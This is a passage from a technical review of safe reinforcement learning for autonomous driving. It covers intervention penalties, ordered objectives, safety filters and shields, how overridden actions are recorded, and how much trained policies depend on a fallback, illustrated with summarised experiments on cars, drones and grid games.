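Under certain assumptions, a designer can calculate a penalty that ranks every unsafe drive below every safe one. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends the previous section's argument about a minimum penalty. Its system, SAGE, predicts the next few steps and computes a "fear" signal from the expected safety violations and the prediction's uncertainty. If fear exceeds a threshold, an expert controller takes over. Training also subtracts fear from the policy's score, and an actual violation, such as a collision, ends the drive and incurs a penalty of $C$.

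As before, the penalty must be large enough that the best possible unsafe drive, with reward $r_{\max}$ for $H$ steps, scores below the worst possible safe one, with reward $r_{\min}$ throughout. The proof now also includes fear, set to its lowest value $f_{\min}$ in the unsafe drive and its highest value $f_{\max}$ in the safe one.

With $w$ as the weight on fear, a single penalty at the end must satisfy

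$$C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^H(1-\gamma)} + \frac{w(f_{\max}-f_{\min})}{\gamma^H} - \frac{r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

In the earlier queue example, fear between 0 and 1 with a weight of 1 raises the required penalty from 14.5 to 15.7.

However, the derivation seems to understate the effect of fear, because it subtracts fear once per drive, while the training formulas subtract it at every step. Subtracting it at every step raises the required penalty in this example to about 137.

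The bound on the penalty can also be far larger than a task needs. Suppose ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, but arriving earns a one-time reward of 100. The formula assumes that 100 is available at every step, so the bound rises from about 23 to more than 2,200.

Hu and colleagues assume that rewards and fear have known limits and that, once the car enters an unsafe course, a violation is certain within $H$ steps. The second assumption excludes most risky driving, such as overtaking before a bend, which only occasionally ends in a crash.

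A penalty that ranks every crash below every safe drive can also still give a policy that sometimes crashes a higher average return than one that never does. In the queue example, ignoring fear, a penalty of 15.7 leaves the best safe drive with 10 points and the best unsafe one with about −11. Suppose a careful policy always returns 5 points, while a bold one returns 10 when it succeeds and about −11 when it crashes. The bold policy's successes return 5 points more than the careful policy, and its crashes return about 21 points less than its successes. By the break-even formula, the bold policy scores higher on average if it crashes in less than about 24% of drives.

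Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, show what it takes to cover chance as well. Like Lazarus and colleagues, they train the switch. For a system with $n$ states, no randomness and no negative rewards, they prove that a penalty of

$$\frac{r_{\max}}{\gamma^n(1-\gamma)}$$

makes the optimal switching policy safe whenever a safe one exists. A fixed policy in such a system either enters an unsafe state within $n$ steps or repeats a safe loop forever. If it does enter one, the discounted penalty outweighs everything it could earn elsewhere.

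If transitions are random, the penalty must also be divided by the probability of the least likely path of $n$ steps. As in the break-even formula, ruling out a one-in-a-million risk takes a penalty of more than a million times the gain. Miller and colleagues replaced $n$ with the episode length in their experiments. For a 150-step test of adaptive cruise control with $\gamma = 0.995$ and a highest reward of 1, the penalty is about 424. If every step had two equally likely outcomes, the penalty would be about $6 \times 10^{47}$, which is too large for a standard 32-bit floating-point number.

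Even without randomness, the theorem applies only to the optimal policy, which training may not find. Miller and colleagues chose the best-performing switch from those that proved safe in evaluation. In one scenario, where a vehicle followed a leader around curves, training produced a safe switch only with a network that had twice as many units per layer. The selected switches stayed safe in all the reported tests, including those with starting positions and speeds outside the training set.

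The driving results of Hu and colleagues also show that a provable ranking doesn't eliminate crashes. In 100 test scenarios that they adapted from recorded traffic to make other drivers more dangerous, SAGE collided in 13.2% of drives and standard SAC in 43.8%. These are averages over five training runs. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because SAGE also learned from expert takeovers and predicted risk.

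### Ordering objectives instead of weighting them

Another approach is to rank the objectives, which avoids having to set how much progress can offset a loss of safety. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2026) ranks five: safety, risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort. Safety covers collisions and leaving the road, while risk covers driving too close to other road users. The network estimates a separate distribution of returns for each objective. The car first removes the actions that are clearly worse for safety, then those clearly worse for risk, and so on down the list. It chooses at random among the actions that remain. During training, the updates for each objective use only the actions that remain after filtering by the higher-ranked objectives.

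A strict order of objectives would bring back the problem of waiting forever, because standing still nearly always gives slightly more clearance than driving, and no amount of progress could compensate for that. The method therefore ignores differences below a tolerance $\varepsilon$. For each objective, it scores an action by how far its return distribution falls short of the best available return at every percentile.

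Suppose the safety scores are −0.05 for slowing down, −0.15 for keeping speed and −0.60 for accelerating. With a tolerance of 0.2, slowing down and keeping speed count as equally safe, and accelerating is ruled out. If the two also tie on risk and lane keeping, the car keeps its speed because that makes more progress. With a tolerance of zero it would slow down, and with 0.6 it could accelerate.

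Abouelazm and colleagues tested the method in CARLA at three intersections without traffic lights, none of which the policy had seen in training. The baseline was an IQN policy that learned from a weighted sum of the same objectives. The table shows collision rates, then the share of drives completed successfully. Traffic density is the number of active road users as a share of the maximum.

| Traffic density | Weighted sum | Ordered, tolerance 0.4 | Ordered, tolerance 0.2 |
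|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24.8% / 73.7% | 21.7% / 76.3% | 17.5% / 81.6% |
| 0.75 | 47.2% / 51.3% | 40.3% / 58.0% | 31.4% / 67.9% |
| 1.0 | 53.8% / 43.4% | 51.2% / 45.5% | 35.3% / 63.7% |

With the tolerance at 0.2, the car also covered more of its route than the baseline at every density, so it did not gain safety by standing still. Separate estimates alone do not explain the improvement, because a version that averaged them instead of ordering them collided more often than the baseline. The results come from three training runs per method.

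The designer still has to choose the tolerance. In the densest traffic, the ordered policy with a tolerance of 0.4 did barely better than the weighted sum, and most of the improvement came from halving the tolerance. The system also has no emergency fallback, which it would clearly need because the car collides in 35% of drives. Avoiding interventions could be a separate objective, ranked below avoiding collisions and above making progress, but the experiments don't test this.

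### Rewarding the policy for choosing the fallback

A designer can instead give the policy a positive reward for choosing the fallback. The evidence for this approach comes from a maze rather than from driving. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to move through a 15-by-15 grid. Reaching the goal within 50 steps earned 1 point, while hitting a wall or running out of time earned nothing. The fallback was a safe square at the end of a short, clear passage, and reaching it earned a fixed reward between 0 and 1.

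Heading for the goal is worthwhile when the chance of success exceeds the fallback reward. A reward of 0.3 should therefore lead to a policy that tries for the goal whenever it has more than a 30% chance. Standard training did not produce this behaviour:

| Fallback reward | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | The policy stopped using the fallback and made many errors |
| 0.2 | It sometimes reached the goal but soon stopped improving, and mostly used the fallback |
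| 0.3 or more | It used only the fallback |

The policy's initial success rate was close to 0.2, so a fallback reward of 0.3 made the safe square the better choice at the start, even though every maze was solvable and practice could have raised the success rate. Arora and colleagues show why the policy then gets stuck. As the probability of one outcome approaches 1, the policy almost never tries anything else, so the expected learning signal shrinks towards zero. Rewarding randomness did not prevent the collapse.

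A driving policy could get stuck in a similar way if a large intervention penalty makes waiting the best choice before the policy has learned to cross. The maze experiment doesn't test this, because its policy chooses the fallback, whereas in a car the switching logic imposes it, and a wrong move in the maze harms nobody.

Arora and colleagues propose changing the training objective instead of searching for the right reward. With $c_f$ as the fallback reward, their method maximises

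$$(1-c_f)\log P(\text{success}) + c_f\log\big(1-P(\text{error})\big)$$

The logarithm of the success probability falls without limit as success becomes rarer, so the expected learning signal stays strong even when the policy nearly always uses the fallback. In the maze, this method reached the goal more often and made fewer errors than the alternatives, including one that kept adjusting the fallback reward to match the current success rate. The method still needs some successful attempts to learn from. With a fallback reward of 0.8, training collapsed when each update used 16 or 32 attempts per maze, but not with 64.

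## What the learner is taught when its action is overridden

Reinforcement learning records each step as a state, an action, a reward and the next state. An intervention makes the action entry ambiguous, because the policy proposed one action and the car executed another. Suppose a car is closing in on a slower lorry, and the safety filter only allows braking at 2 m/s² or harder. The policy proposes holding speed, and the filter makes the car brake. The learning algorithm can record that holding speed kept the gap safe, which describes the car and its filter together, or that braking did, which describes the car alone.

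### Replacement, projection and masking

The choice matters more when the executed action differs greatly from the proposed one, and the size of that difference depends on the type of filter. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish action replacement, action projection and action masking. To illustrate each, suppose the car can accelerate at between −8 and +3 m/s² and the policy proposes +3 behind the lorry.

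Action replacement substitutes a safe action that need not resemble the one the policy proposed. The replacement can be fixed, as with an emergency brake that applies −8 whatever the policy proposed. A filter can also pick the replacement at random from the safe range, here −8 to −2.

Action projection executes the safe action closest to the proposal, here −2:

$$\tilde a = \arg\min_{\hat a}\ \text{dist}(a,\hat a) \quad \text{subject to } \hat a \text{ being safe in state } s$$

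Action masking removes the need for overrides by letting the policy choose only among actions already verified as safe. When the list of actions is short, the filter sets the probability of each unsafe action to zero and scales up the other probabilities so that they add up to one. For example, if the policy would accelerate with a probability of 50%, hold its speed with 30% and brake with 20%, and only accelerating is unsafe, masking raises the probability of holding speed to 60% and of braking to 40%.

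Masking is harder with continuous actions. Krasowski and colleagues, who found no earlier method for this case, shrink the policy's full range of actions to fit the safe range, which requires both ranges to have the same centre. In the example, the full range is centred on −2.5 m/s², so the method could use only the part of the safe range between −3 and −2 m/s², and the car could not brake harder than 3 m/s².

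A fixed replacement needs only one safe action, whereas masking needs the full set of safe actions. Projection has to solve an optimisation problem at every unsafe step, and Krasowski and colleagues found that small numerical errors could leave the problem without a solution. Projection also tends to leave the system at the edge of safety, so a car that always brakes just hard enough has little room for error at the next step.

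*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh et al., 2018) introduced the term "shield" to reinforcement learning and presented one of the earliest methods with hard guarantees. The engineer writes the safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the car never enters an occupied cell". A program turns the rule into a checker for individual actions. The policy ranks several actions, and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one, or a random safe action if none of them is safe. The method suits only small problems with separate, countable states, because the effort of building the checker grows exponentially with the number of states.

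All three types of filter are common in driving research. Of the 47 papers in the survey by Krasowski and colleagues, 18 deal with driving, of which seven use replacement, five projection and six masking. The few direct comparisons have conflicting results. Brosowsky and colleagues found that agents learned adaptive cruise control slightly faster with masking than with projection. In Wang's (2022) motion-planning study, agents reached the goal less often with masking than with projection, but Krasowski and colleagues note that the masked policy had only three actions to choose from.

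### Four ways to record an override

Suppose the step behind the lorry earns an ordinary reward of 0.5 and the intervention penalty is 1. Krasowski and colleagues compare four ways to store this step. In all four, the next state is the one the car actually reached.

| Record | Stored action | Stored reward |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action, plain reward | 0 | 0.5 |
| Proposed action with penalty | 0 | −0.5 |
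| Executed action | −2 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0, and separately −2 | −0.5, and separately 0.5 |

On-policy algorithms such as PPO are a poor match for the executed action. They compare the actions in a batch with what the current policy would do, and assume that the policy itself chose them. The basic update shifts the policy in the direction

$$\Psi(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $\Psi$ measures how much better than expected the action turned out. Suppose the policy draws its accelerations from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s². For the mean, the second factor is $(a-0)/0.5^2$. A typical proposal of 0.5 gives a factor of 2. Recording the projected action of −2 gives −8, and recording an emergency brake at −8 gives −32, so a single override can outweigh many ordinary steps.

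The update can also push the policy the wrong way. If the emergency stop loses progress and the outcome is worse than expected, $\Psi$ is negative. The algorithm then makes braking less likely and raises the mean acceleration, even though a high acceleration triggered the brake.

Off-policy algorithms such as DQN and SAC can learn from any action, so the executed action gives them correct information about braking, but no information about the action the network proposed. If the network overestimates the value of holding speed, no record corrects this estimate, and the policy may keep proposing to hold speed. Storing both actions avoids this problem. Alshiekh and colleagues trained on the executed action and suggested storing both as an option.

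The executed action may also be missing from the policy's list of actions. A policy that chooses between "keep lane" and "change left" has no entry for full braking, and neither does a left-turn policy that controls only the throttle. In such cases only the proposed action can be stored, which is why Krasowski and colleagues did not test storing the executed action with their fixed fallback.

### Results with a pendulum and a quadrotor

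Krasowski and colleagues compared the filters and records on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and keeping a four-rotor drone steady in a vertical plane. They used a constant penalty and trained each combination ten times with five algorithms: DQN, SAC, PPO with continuous actions, PPO with discrete actions, and TD3. TD3 is an off-policy algorithm whose policy returns one action for each state instead of a probability distribution. Training lasted 60,000 steps for the pendulum and 200,000 for the drone.

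All the filters prevented every safety violation. The differences between them were clearer on the drone, where replacement with a random safe action earned more reward on average than projection or masking and intervened less. The table gives the drone test results for four of the algorithms. Each cell shows the reward (closer to zero is better) and the share of steps on which the filter intervened.

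| Record | PPO, continuous | PPO, discrete | TD3 | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed, plain reward | −0.39 / 23% | −0.13 / 2% | −0.19 / 12% | −0.15 / 5% |
| Proposed with penalty | −0.28 / 10% | −0.11 / 0% | −0.21 / 13% | −0.15 / 5% |
| Executed | −0.43 / 86% | −0.42 / 82% | −0.18 / 7% | −0.15 / 5% |
| Both | −0.36 / 41% | −0.38 / 32% | −0.21 / 6% | −0.16 / 5% |

The results fit the theory. Learning from the executed action badly damaged both PPO policies, which relied on the filter in more than 80% of steps, but did not harm TD3 or SAC. Krasowski and colleagues recommend training on the proposed action with a penalty where possible, and on the executed action only with off-policy algorithms. Averaged over all five algorithms during training, the penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, although in the table only PPO benefits from it.

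A fixed fallback resembles an emergency brake more closely than a random safe action does. When a stabilising controller took over after each unsafe proposal, the penalty had a larger effect:

| Algorithm | Plain reward | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | −0.27 / 27% | −0.31 / 8% |
| PPO, discrete | −0.34 / 41% | −0.19 / 1% |
| TD3 | −0.26 / 5% | −0.20 / 5% |
| SAC | −0.21 / 17% | −0.17 / 4% |

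Interventions fell sharply for three of the four algorithms. For continuous PPO, this came with a slightly lower reward, although the difference is well within the spread of its results.

The penalty suits both tasks. A drone that hovers steadily stays far from any safety limit, so the same behaviour earns reward and avoids the filter. Merging into dense traffic requires a car to approach the limit, so the penalty can conflict with the task.

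### Action aliasing

With a projection filter and no penalty, the car behind the lorry executes −2 m/s² whether the policy proposes 0 or +3, so both proposals lead to the same next state and the same reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. These outcomes don't show the learner that 0 is closer to being safe than +3, so they don't push the policy from +3 towards 0.

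A constant penalty separates safe proposals from unsafe ones, but still treats all unsafe ones alike. A penalty that depends on the size of the correction also ranks the unsafe ones. With $w$ as the weight, the penalties in the example are:

| Proposal | Executed | Constant | Proportional to the correction | Squared correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1.9 | −2 | $w$ | $0.1w$ | $0.01w$ |
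| 0 | −2 | $w$ | $2w$ | $4w$ |
| +3 | −2 | $w$ | $5w$ | $25w$ |

Markgraf and colleagues use the squared penalty, a common choice. It strongly discourages large corrections but barely penalizes very small ones, so a policy can keep triggering the filter by a narrow margin.

For motion planning, Wang proposed a penalty proportional to the filter's correction. Her filter uses a control barrier function, a number that is positive in safe states and reaches zero at the safety limit. Such a filter restricts how fast this number may fall, with a stricter restriction closer to zero. For a car following a lorry, the number could be the gap minus the minimum safe gap. The car may then close a large gap quickly but a small one only slowly, and the filter changes the acceleration by the smallest amount needed to enforce this.

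According to Markgraf and colleagues, a 2023 study of electricity pricing found that policies trained with proportional penalties often outperformed those trained with constant penalties or none. Bejarano and colleagues (2025) confirmed this with real quadrotors, but neither experiment involved driving.

Penalties based on the size of the correction are less suited to an emergency brake. If the brake always applies −8 m/s², a proposal of −1.9 m/s² is corrected by 6.1 m/s², even if −2 m/s² would have been safe. The penalty would then mostly reflect the strength of the brake. A designer could instead penalize the distance from the proposed action to the nearest one that passes the safety check, if the check can find it.

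### A filter in the environment or in the policy

A designer can include a projection filter in training in two ways. One is to treat it as part of the environment, as if the car didn't respond to unsafe commands. The learning algorithm then stays unchanged and stores the proposed action. The other is to attach the filter to the end of the policy network. The combined policy then produces only safe actions, and the algorithm calculates how each executed action would change if the network's output changed.

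Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same whether the filter is treated as part of the policy or as part of the environment. In both designs, the learner proposes an action, the filter corrects it, the car moves, and the reward follows.

For some algorithms, the learning process is identical too. Advantage Actor-Critic (A2C), an on-policy method, estimates the value of states but not of individual actions. A2C makes the same updates with both designs if it starts from the same network.

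TD3 behaves differently, because it improves the policy by following the slope of the estimated action value. This estimate comes from a second network, the critic. With the filter in the environment, the update for a policy $\pi_\theta$ uses

$$\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s)\,\nabla_a Q(s,a)$$

Behind the lorry, every proposal above −2 has the same true value, so a perfect critic is flat there and its slope is zero. The policy gets no signal to brake. With the filter $\Phi$ in the policy, the update contains an extra factor:

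$$\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s)\,\nabla_a\Phi(s,a)\,\nabla_{\tilde a} Q(s,\tilde a)$$

Here $\tilde a$ is the executed action. The filter outputs −2 for every proposal in the unsafe range, so the factor $\nabla_a\Phi$ is zero there. If the policy also steers and the filter limits only the acceleration, the policy still receives a learning signal for steering.

The loss of signal is usually worse when the filter is part of the policy, because the filter's derivative is exactly zero regardless of the critic's accuracy. Otherwise, the critic may still give the policy some gradient, since it is an approximation and rarely perfectly flat.

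The remedies differ as well. With the filter in the environment, a penalty on the correction gives the critic a slope in the unsafe range. With the filter in the policy, a penalty in the reward can't restore the signal, because the update still multiplies it by zero. Markgraf and colleagues compare two remedies that bypass the filter:

- An extra term in the policy's training objective directly penalises the distance between the proposed and executed actions. It moves unsafe proposals to the edge of the safe range but no further, and ignores what happens at later steps.
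- A separate "penalty critic", which they propose, estimates the total discounted penalties that will follow a proposal. It can move the policy well inside the safe range if this avoids later corrections.

There is even less reason to treat an emergency brake as part of the policy. Once active, it applies the same braking whatever the policy proposes, so no learning signal passes back through it to the policy. It is simpler to treat the brake as part of the environment and penalise interventions.

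### How the penalties performed

Markgraf and colleagues tested these designs on four tasks. They again used a pendulum and a drone, and added a building's energy system and a navigation task in which a point-shaped robot looks for the shortest path to a goal, with at least one obstacle always in the way. The navigation task is the closest to driving, because the best safe path runs along the edge of the safe region. They trained each version seven times and tested each trained agent on ten random seeds.

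Without any remedy, TD3 usually did better with the filter in the environment than in the policy. It scored −49 against −66 on the drone, −34 against −51 in navigation and −16 against −26 on the energy task. On the pendulum, it did slightly better with the filter in the policy. Several training runs with the filter in the policy failed to converge.

The next table shows the effect of the squared penalty when the filter was part of the environment. Each cell gives the average return, where values closer to zero are better, and the number of interventions per episode.

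| Task and algorithm | No penalty | $w=0.1$ | $w=0.5$ | $w=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, TD3 | −12 / 0 | −13 / 0 | −29 / 0 | −45 / 0 |
| Pendulum, A2C | −177 / 170 | −33 / 1 | −25 / 0 | −156 / 39 |
| Drone, TD3 | −49 / 194 | −50 / 170 | −44 / 64 | −43 / 46 |
| Drone, A2C | −66 / 200 | −50 / 162 | −53 / 98 | −52 / 80 |
| Energy, TD3 | −16 / 17 | −19 / 3 | −20 / 0 | −21 / 0 |
| Energy, A2C | −14 / 17 | −14 / 13 | −14 / 7 | −13 / 2 |
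| Navigation, TD3 | −34 / 84 | −34 / 86 | −33 / 80 | −48 / 97 |
| Navigation, A2C | −19 / 57 | −22 / 66 | −41 / 97 | −56 / 100 |

On the drone, the penalty reduced interventions and improved the return. On the pendulum, it rescued A2C at low weights but harmed TD3, which hardly needed the filter. A heavy penalty early in training may have made TD3 too cautious, even though its final policy would have avoided the filter anyway.

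The navigation results are a reason for caution in driving. At high penalty weights, the return fell and the robot triggered the filter more often, up to 100 times per episode. Markgraf and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the conflict between reaching the goal and staying safe. The squared penalty may also contribute. A robot that hovers at the edge of an obstacle needs only tiny corrections, so it could trigger the filter at every step and incur very little penalty. The number of interventions alone would then be a misleading measure of how unsafe the proposed actions are.

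The remedies for a filter in the policy worked better in navigation. With the extra training term at a weight of 0.5, TD3 scored −26 and triggered the filter 44 times per episode. Across the four tasks, at least one of the two remedies matched or beat TD3 with a penalty in the reward. But these comparisons use the best weight for each method, and the results vary widely between test episodes. Putting the filter in the policy also took roughly 3 to 12 times as much computing time.

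### Fallbacks that last many steps

A projection filter corrects one action at a time, but an emergency stop can last dozens of steps. The policy's proposals may have no effect during that time, so storing each one as the cause of the next state would fill the training data with noise. The algorithm also has to determine how much the situation after the stop should affect its evaluation of the action that triggered the stop.

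*ReBound* (Honda, Kada and Hosogaya, 2026) addresses this problem for a different kind of fallback, one that repairs failures rather than preventing them. It trains a 1/10-scale car to drive fast on a real track without human help. When the car hits a wall, a second controller takes over, backs it away and returns control once the car has gone a set number of steps without a collision.

Off-policy algorithms commonly treat a collision as the end of the episode, so the target for the action value is just the immediate reward. ReBound stores the failed action and the whole recovery as a single long step instead:

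$$y = r_t + \gamma^{L}\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here $s'$ is the state in which the policy regains control, and $L$ is the number of time steps until then. A problem with steps of varying length is called a semi-Markov decision process. The recovery earns no reward, so that the policy isn't penalized when the other controller has to reverse.

Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.99, the car makes 20 decisions per second, and the state after recovery is worth 50 points. The three ways of handling the recovery then credit the failed action with very different amounts of future reward:

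| Treatment of the recovery | Recovery takes 3 s | Recovery takes 1 s |
|---|---|---|
| End of the episode | 0 | 0 |
| ReBound | 27 | 40 |
| One ordinary step | 49.5 | 49.5 |

The difference between the top two rows is the hidden penalty of ending an episode. Honda and colleagues show that this penalty grows as recovery gets faster, when a designer would want it to shrink. Counting the recovery as one ordinary step penalizes too little, because it ignores the lost time. They argue that this overestimates the value of crashing and makes learning unstable.

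Without episode endings, all values include a large shared amount from the car's average reward. An average of 0.5 points per step adds 50 points to every value at $\gamma=0.99$. ReBound subtracts a running estimate of this average from each reward, subtracting more for longer steps. This shifts all values by the same amount, so the ranking of actions stays the same, but the network becomes easier to train.

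In simulation, ReBound learned to drive faster than both a conventional model-based controller and methods with the usual value updates, and its value estimates near collisions were more accurate. Honda and colleagues also report that it drove faster than existing methods on the real car, whether or not people reset the car by hand during training. The real tracks were indoor loops, one of them about 13 metres long, with soft hoses as walls. A crash there delays the car by only a few seconds, so a collision can be treated as recoverable, which would make no sense for a full-size car.

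However, an emergency stop that prevents a collision is recoverable, so the same update could suit it. With the penalty of 25 points per step from the earlier example, a two-second stop at 10 steps per second would become a single record with a discounted penalty of 455 points, followed by 82% of the value of the state after the stop. The action that triggered the brake would receive the whole penalty in one update. In ordinary one-step learning, the penalty reaches that action gradually, through the value estimates for each step of the stop.

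Storing an intervention as a single long record works only if the policy can't influence how long the fallback keeps control. Otherwise, the record would discard the proposals that can end the intervention early.

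## What happens when the fallback is removed after training

When a policy trains with a fallback, it learns from driving that both controllers produced, so the fallback may account for more of the safety record than the policy does. Dependence is the loss of safety or performance when such a policy has to drive alone. Experiments that switch the fallback off after training usually find a large loss. Penalising the policy for interventions reduces this loss but doesn't always remove it.

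### Testing each policy with the fallback on and off

To measure dependence, researchers train one policy with the fallback and another without it, then test each policy both ways. Let $C_{\text{on,off}}$ be the collision rate of a policy that trained with the fallback on and takes the test with it off, and name the other three combinations in the same way. Three differences are informative:

- $C_{\text{on,off}} - C_{\text{on,on}}$ is the dependence of the policy that trained with the fallback.
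- $C_{\text{on,off}} - C_{\text{off,off}}$ is the effect of protected training on a policy's ability to drive alone. Dependence by itself doesn't show this, because any imperfect policy crashes more often without a fallback.
- $C_{\text{on,on}} - C_{\text{off,on}}$ shows whether training with the fallback helps or harms a car that will keep it.

How a policy drives without the fallback also depends on whether the reward penalised interventions. If two policies train with the fallback but only one is penalised for interventions, comparing how they drive without the fallback shows whether the penalty taught the policy to avoid danger by itself. The left-turn ablation compared two such policies, but only with the emergency brake on. Tests should also measure progress, because a policy can avoid most crashes by never moving.

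Training with a fallback can hide the consequences of a mistake. In the earlier delivery-van scene, a policy that isn't penalised for triggering the fallback never crashes during training, because the fallback always takes over 16.2 metres from the van. If the fallback were removed, the policy would still hold its speed and hit the van 1.2 seconds after passing that point.

An intervention penalty discourages this, but the policy still gets no experience of driving at full speed less than 16.2 metres from an obstacle. If it makes a mistake and ends up in that situation without a fallback, its network has to extrapolate from less dangerous situations.

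### Steering past pedestrians in CARLA

In *ShieldNN*, Ferlez, Elnaggar and colleagues (2020) tested policies in the CARLA simulator with their filter on and off. The car had to follow a curved road with stationary pedestrians at random positions. The filter corrects the steering but never brakes. It uses a simplified model of the car's motion to calculate which steering angles will keep the car at least 4 metres from a pedestrian, and adjusts any other angle to fall within that range.

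Ferlez and colleagues used PPO to train one policy on an empty road, one with pedestrians but no filter, and one with both pedestrians and the filter. Hitting a pedestrian or the side of the road ended the episode with a penalty of 100, but the reward did not penalize corrections by the filter. The paper gives the training length as 6,000 episodes in some places and 60,000 in others.

The table shows the share of 200 test drives in which the car hit a pedestrian. For the last column, Ferlez and colleagues also moved the pedestrians randomly away from the kinds of positions used in training.

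| Training | Filter on | Filter off | Filter off, pedestrians shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road, no filter | 0.5% | 99.5% | 79.5% |
| Pedestrians, no filter | 0% | 8.5% | 34% |
| Pedestrians and filter | 0% | 44% | 60% |

The three policies are almost equally safe while the filter is on. When it is turned off, the policy trained with the filter hits a pedestrian about five times as often as the one trained with pedestrians but no filter, and completes an average of 62% of the route compared with 95%.

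The training record helps explain the difference. The protected policy had only three collisions during training, so it almost never received the collision penalty. The unprotected policy's collision rate started at 80% and fell to 47% as it learned. The protected policy still learned something about pedestrians, since it did much better than the policy trained on the empty road. This may be because the reward also included a term for keeping away from obstacles.

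The filter made curb hits more common. By the end of training, the protected policy hit the curb in 30% of episodes, compared with 8% for the unprotected one. Ferlez and colleagues explain that the filter steers the car away from pedestrians and sometimes towards the edge of the road, which its safety rule doesn't cover. They also report more curb hits in testing, but none of the additional hits came from tests on the original track with the filter on. The protected policy completed 100% of the route in those tests, and a curb hit would have ended the drive.

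The experiment is the most direct evidence of dependence in driving, but Ferlez and colleagues describe only one trained policy for each condition, and the pedestrians never move. A steering filter may also affect learning differently from an emergency brake. Because no policy was penalized for corrections, the results don't show whether a penalty would have narrowed the gap between 44% and 8.5%.

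### Penalties for blocked moves in Snake

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) includes the penalised condition. It uses a version of the computer game Snake in which two snakes move through corridors, collect apples and try to cut each other off. While a snake moves towards a crossing, the shield calculates how likely each available corridor is to lead to a collision within a fixed number of steps. It blocks corridors whose risk exceeds a threshold, which is a form of action masking. If every corridor exceeds the threshold, the shield leaves only the safest open.

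Könighofer and colleagues trained deep Q-networks for 270,000 steps each. Some were trained with an "informed" shield, which also gave the network a reward of −100 for every blocked move, the same as for losing the game. In the more demanding version of the task, the reward encouraged the snake to win by cutting off its opponent, which requires getting dangerously close to it. The table shows how many of 1,000 games each policy won. The shield used in testing had a threshold of 1%.

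| Training | Wins with shield | Wins without shield | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 913 | 870 | 43 |
| Shield, no penalty | 906 | 698 | 208 |
| Shield with 1% threshold, penalty | 919 | 776 | 143 |
| Shield with 50% threshold, penalty | 925 | 741 | 184 |

When tested without a shield, the policy trained without one won the most games. Training with an unpenalised shield lowered the number of wins by 172. Adding a penalty with the strict shield recovered 78 of those wins. The permissive shield, which penalised only the most dangerous moves, recovered 43. When tested with the shield on, the four policies differed by amounts small enough to be due to chance.

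The same pattern appeared with a more cautious snake rewarded for collecting apples. The penalty with the strict shield clearly reduced collisions, but the policy trained without a shield still had the fewest.

Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalty is hard to learn from because it applies to a blocked move that might have led to a collision later, not to the move that directly causes one. The policy may therefore struggle to recognise what makes a situation dangerous. Another possible cause is that the snake never reaches the positions that blocked moves would have led to, so it doesn't practise escaping from them.

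### Penalty size and dependence in a drone

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, show that dependence on the filter can vary strongly with the size of the penalty. Their simulated quadrotor had to fly a figure eight within limits on position, speed and tilt. The filter plans 20 steps ahead and changes each command as little as possible while ensuring a safe path remains.

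The protected training combined three measures:

- **Filtering.** The drone executed only commands that the filter had approved or corrected.
- **Correction penalty.** The reward fell by a weight $\alpha$ times the squared size of the correction.
- **Safe resets.** Each episode started in a state from which the filter could find a safe path.

For comparison, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also trained policies without any of these measures, and gave some of those policies a fixed penalty for each step outside the limits. They trained every version five times with PPO and tested it from 100 starting points. The return in the table, which has a maximum of 250, measures only how closely the drone followed the path.

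| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected, no penalty | 200 | 222 |
| Unprotected, penalty of 0.1 for breaking limits | 210 | 222 |
| Protected, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 213 | 11 |
| Protected, $\alpha = 1$ | 214 | 31 |
| Protected, $\alpha = 10$ | 211 | 211 |
| Protected, $\alpha = 100$ | 202 | 202 |

A designer who tested only with the filter on would choose a weight of 1, which gave the highest return. Without the filter, that policy loses 85% of its return. A weight of 10 gives almost the same return with the filter, and on average the policy loses nothing without it, though the loss varies widely, with a standard deviation of 50 points.

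The return doesn't measure safety. Without the filter, all the policies broke the limits, although larger penalties reduced the number of violations. A penalty weight of 10 removed the loss of performance, but the policy still broke the limits. The required path extends slightly beyond the permitted area, so a drone can follow it more closely by breaking the rules. This probably explains why the unprotected policies score higher without the filter.

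Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues varied the weight only with all three measures in place, so the results don't show how much each measure contributes to dependence. Safe resets could increase dependence because the policy never starts in a state that is difficult to recover from.

When a drone kept its filter after training, policies trained with the filter did slightly better than those trained without it. The best policy trained with the filter scored 2% more than the best one trained without it in simulation, and 1.5% more in flights with a real quadrotor. In the real flights, a policy trained with neither the filter nor a penalty did much worse than both. The filter improved safety during training far more. In simulation, the drone broke a limit in about 0.2% of training steps with the filter and in 67% to 83% without it.

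### Removing the shield gradually

A designer can remove the protection partway through training instead of afterward, so that the policy has time to adapt. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) tested this in six small grid worlds in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*. In one, an agent has to reach the opposite corner without meeting patrolling robots whose positions it only partly knows. The shield blocks any move that could lead to a forbidden state or a dead end.

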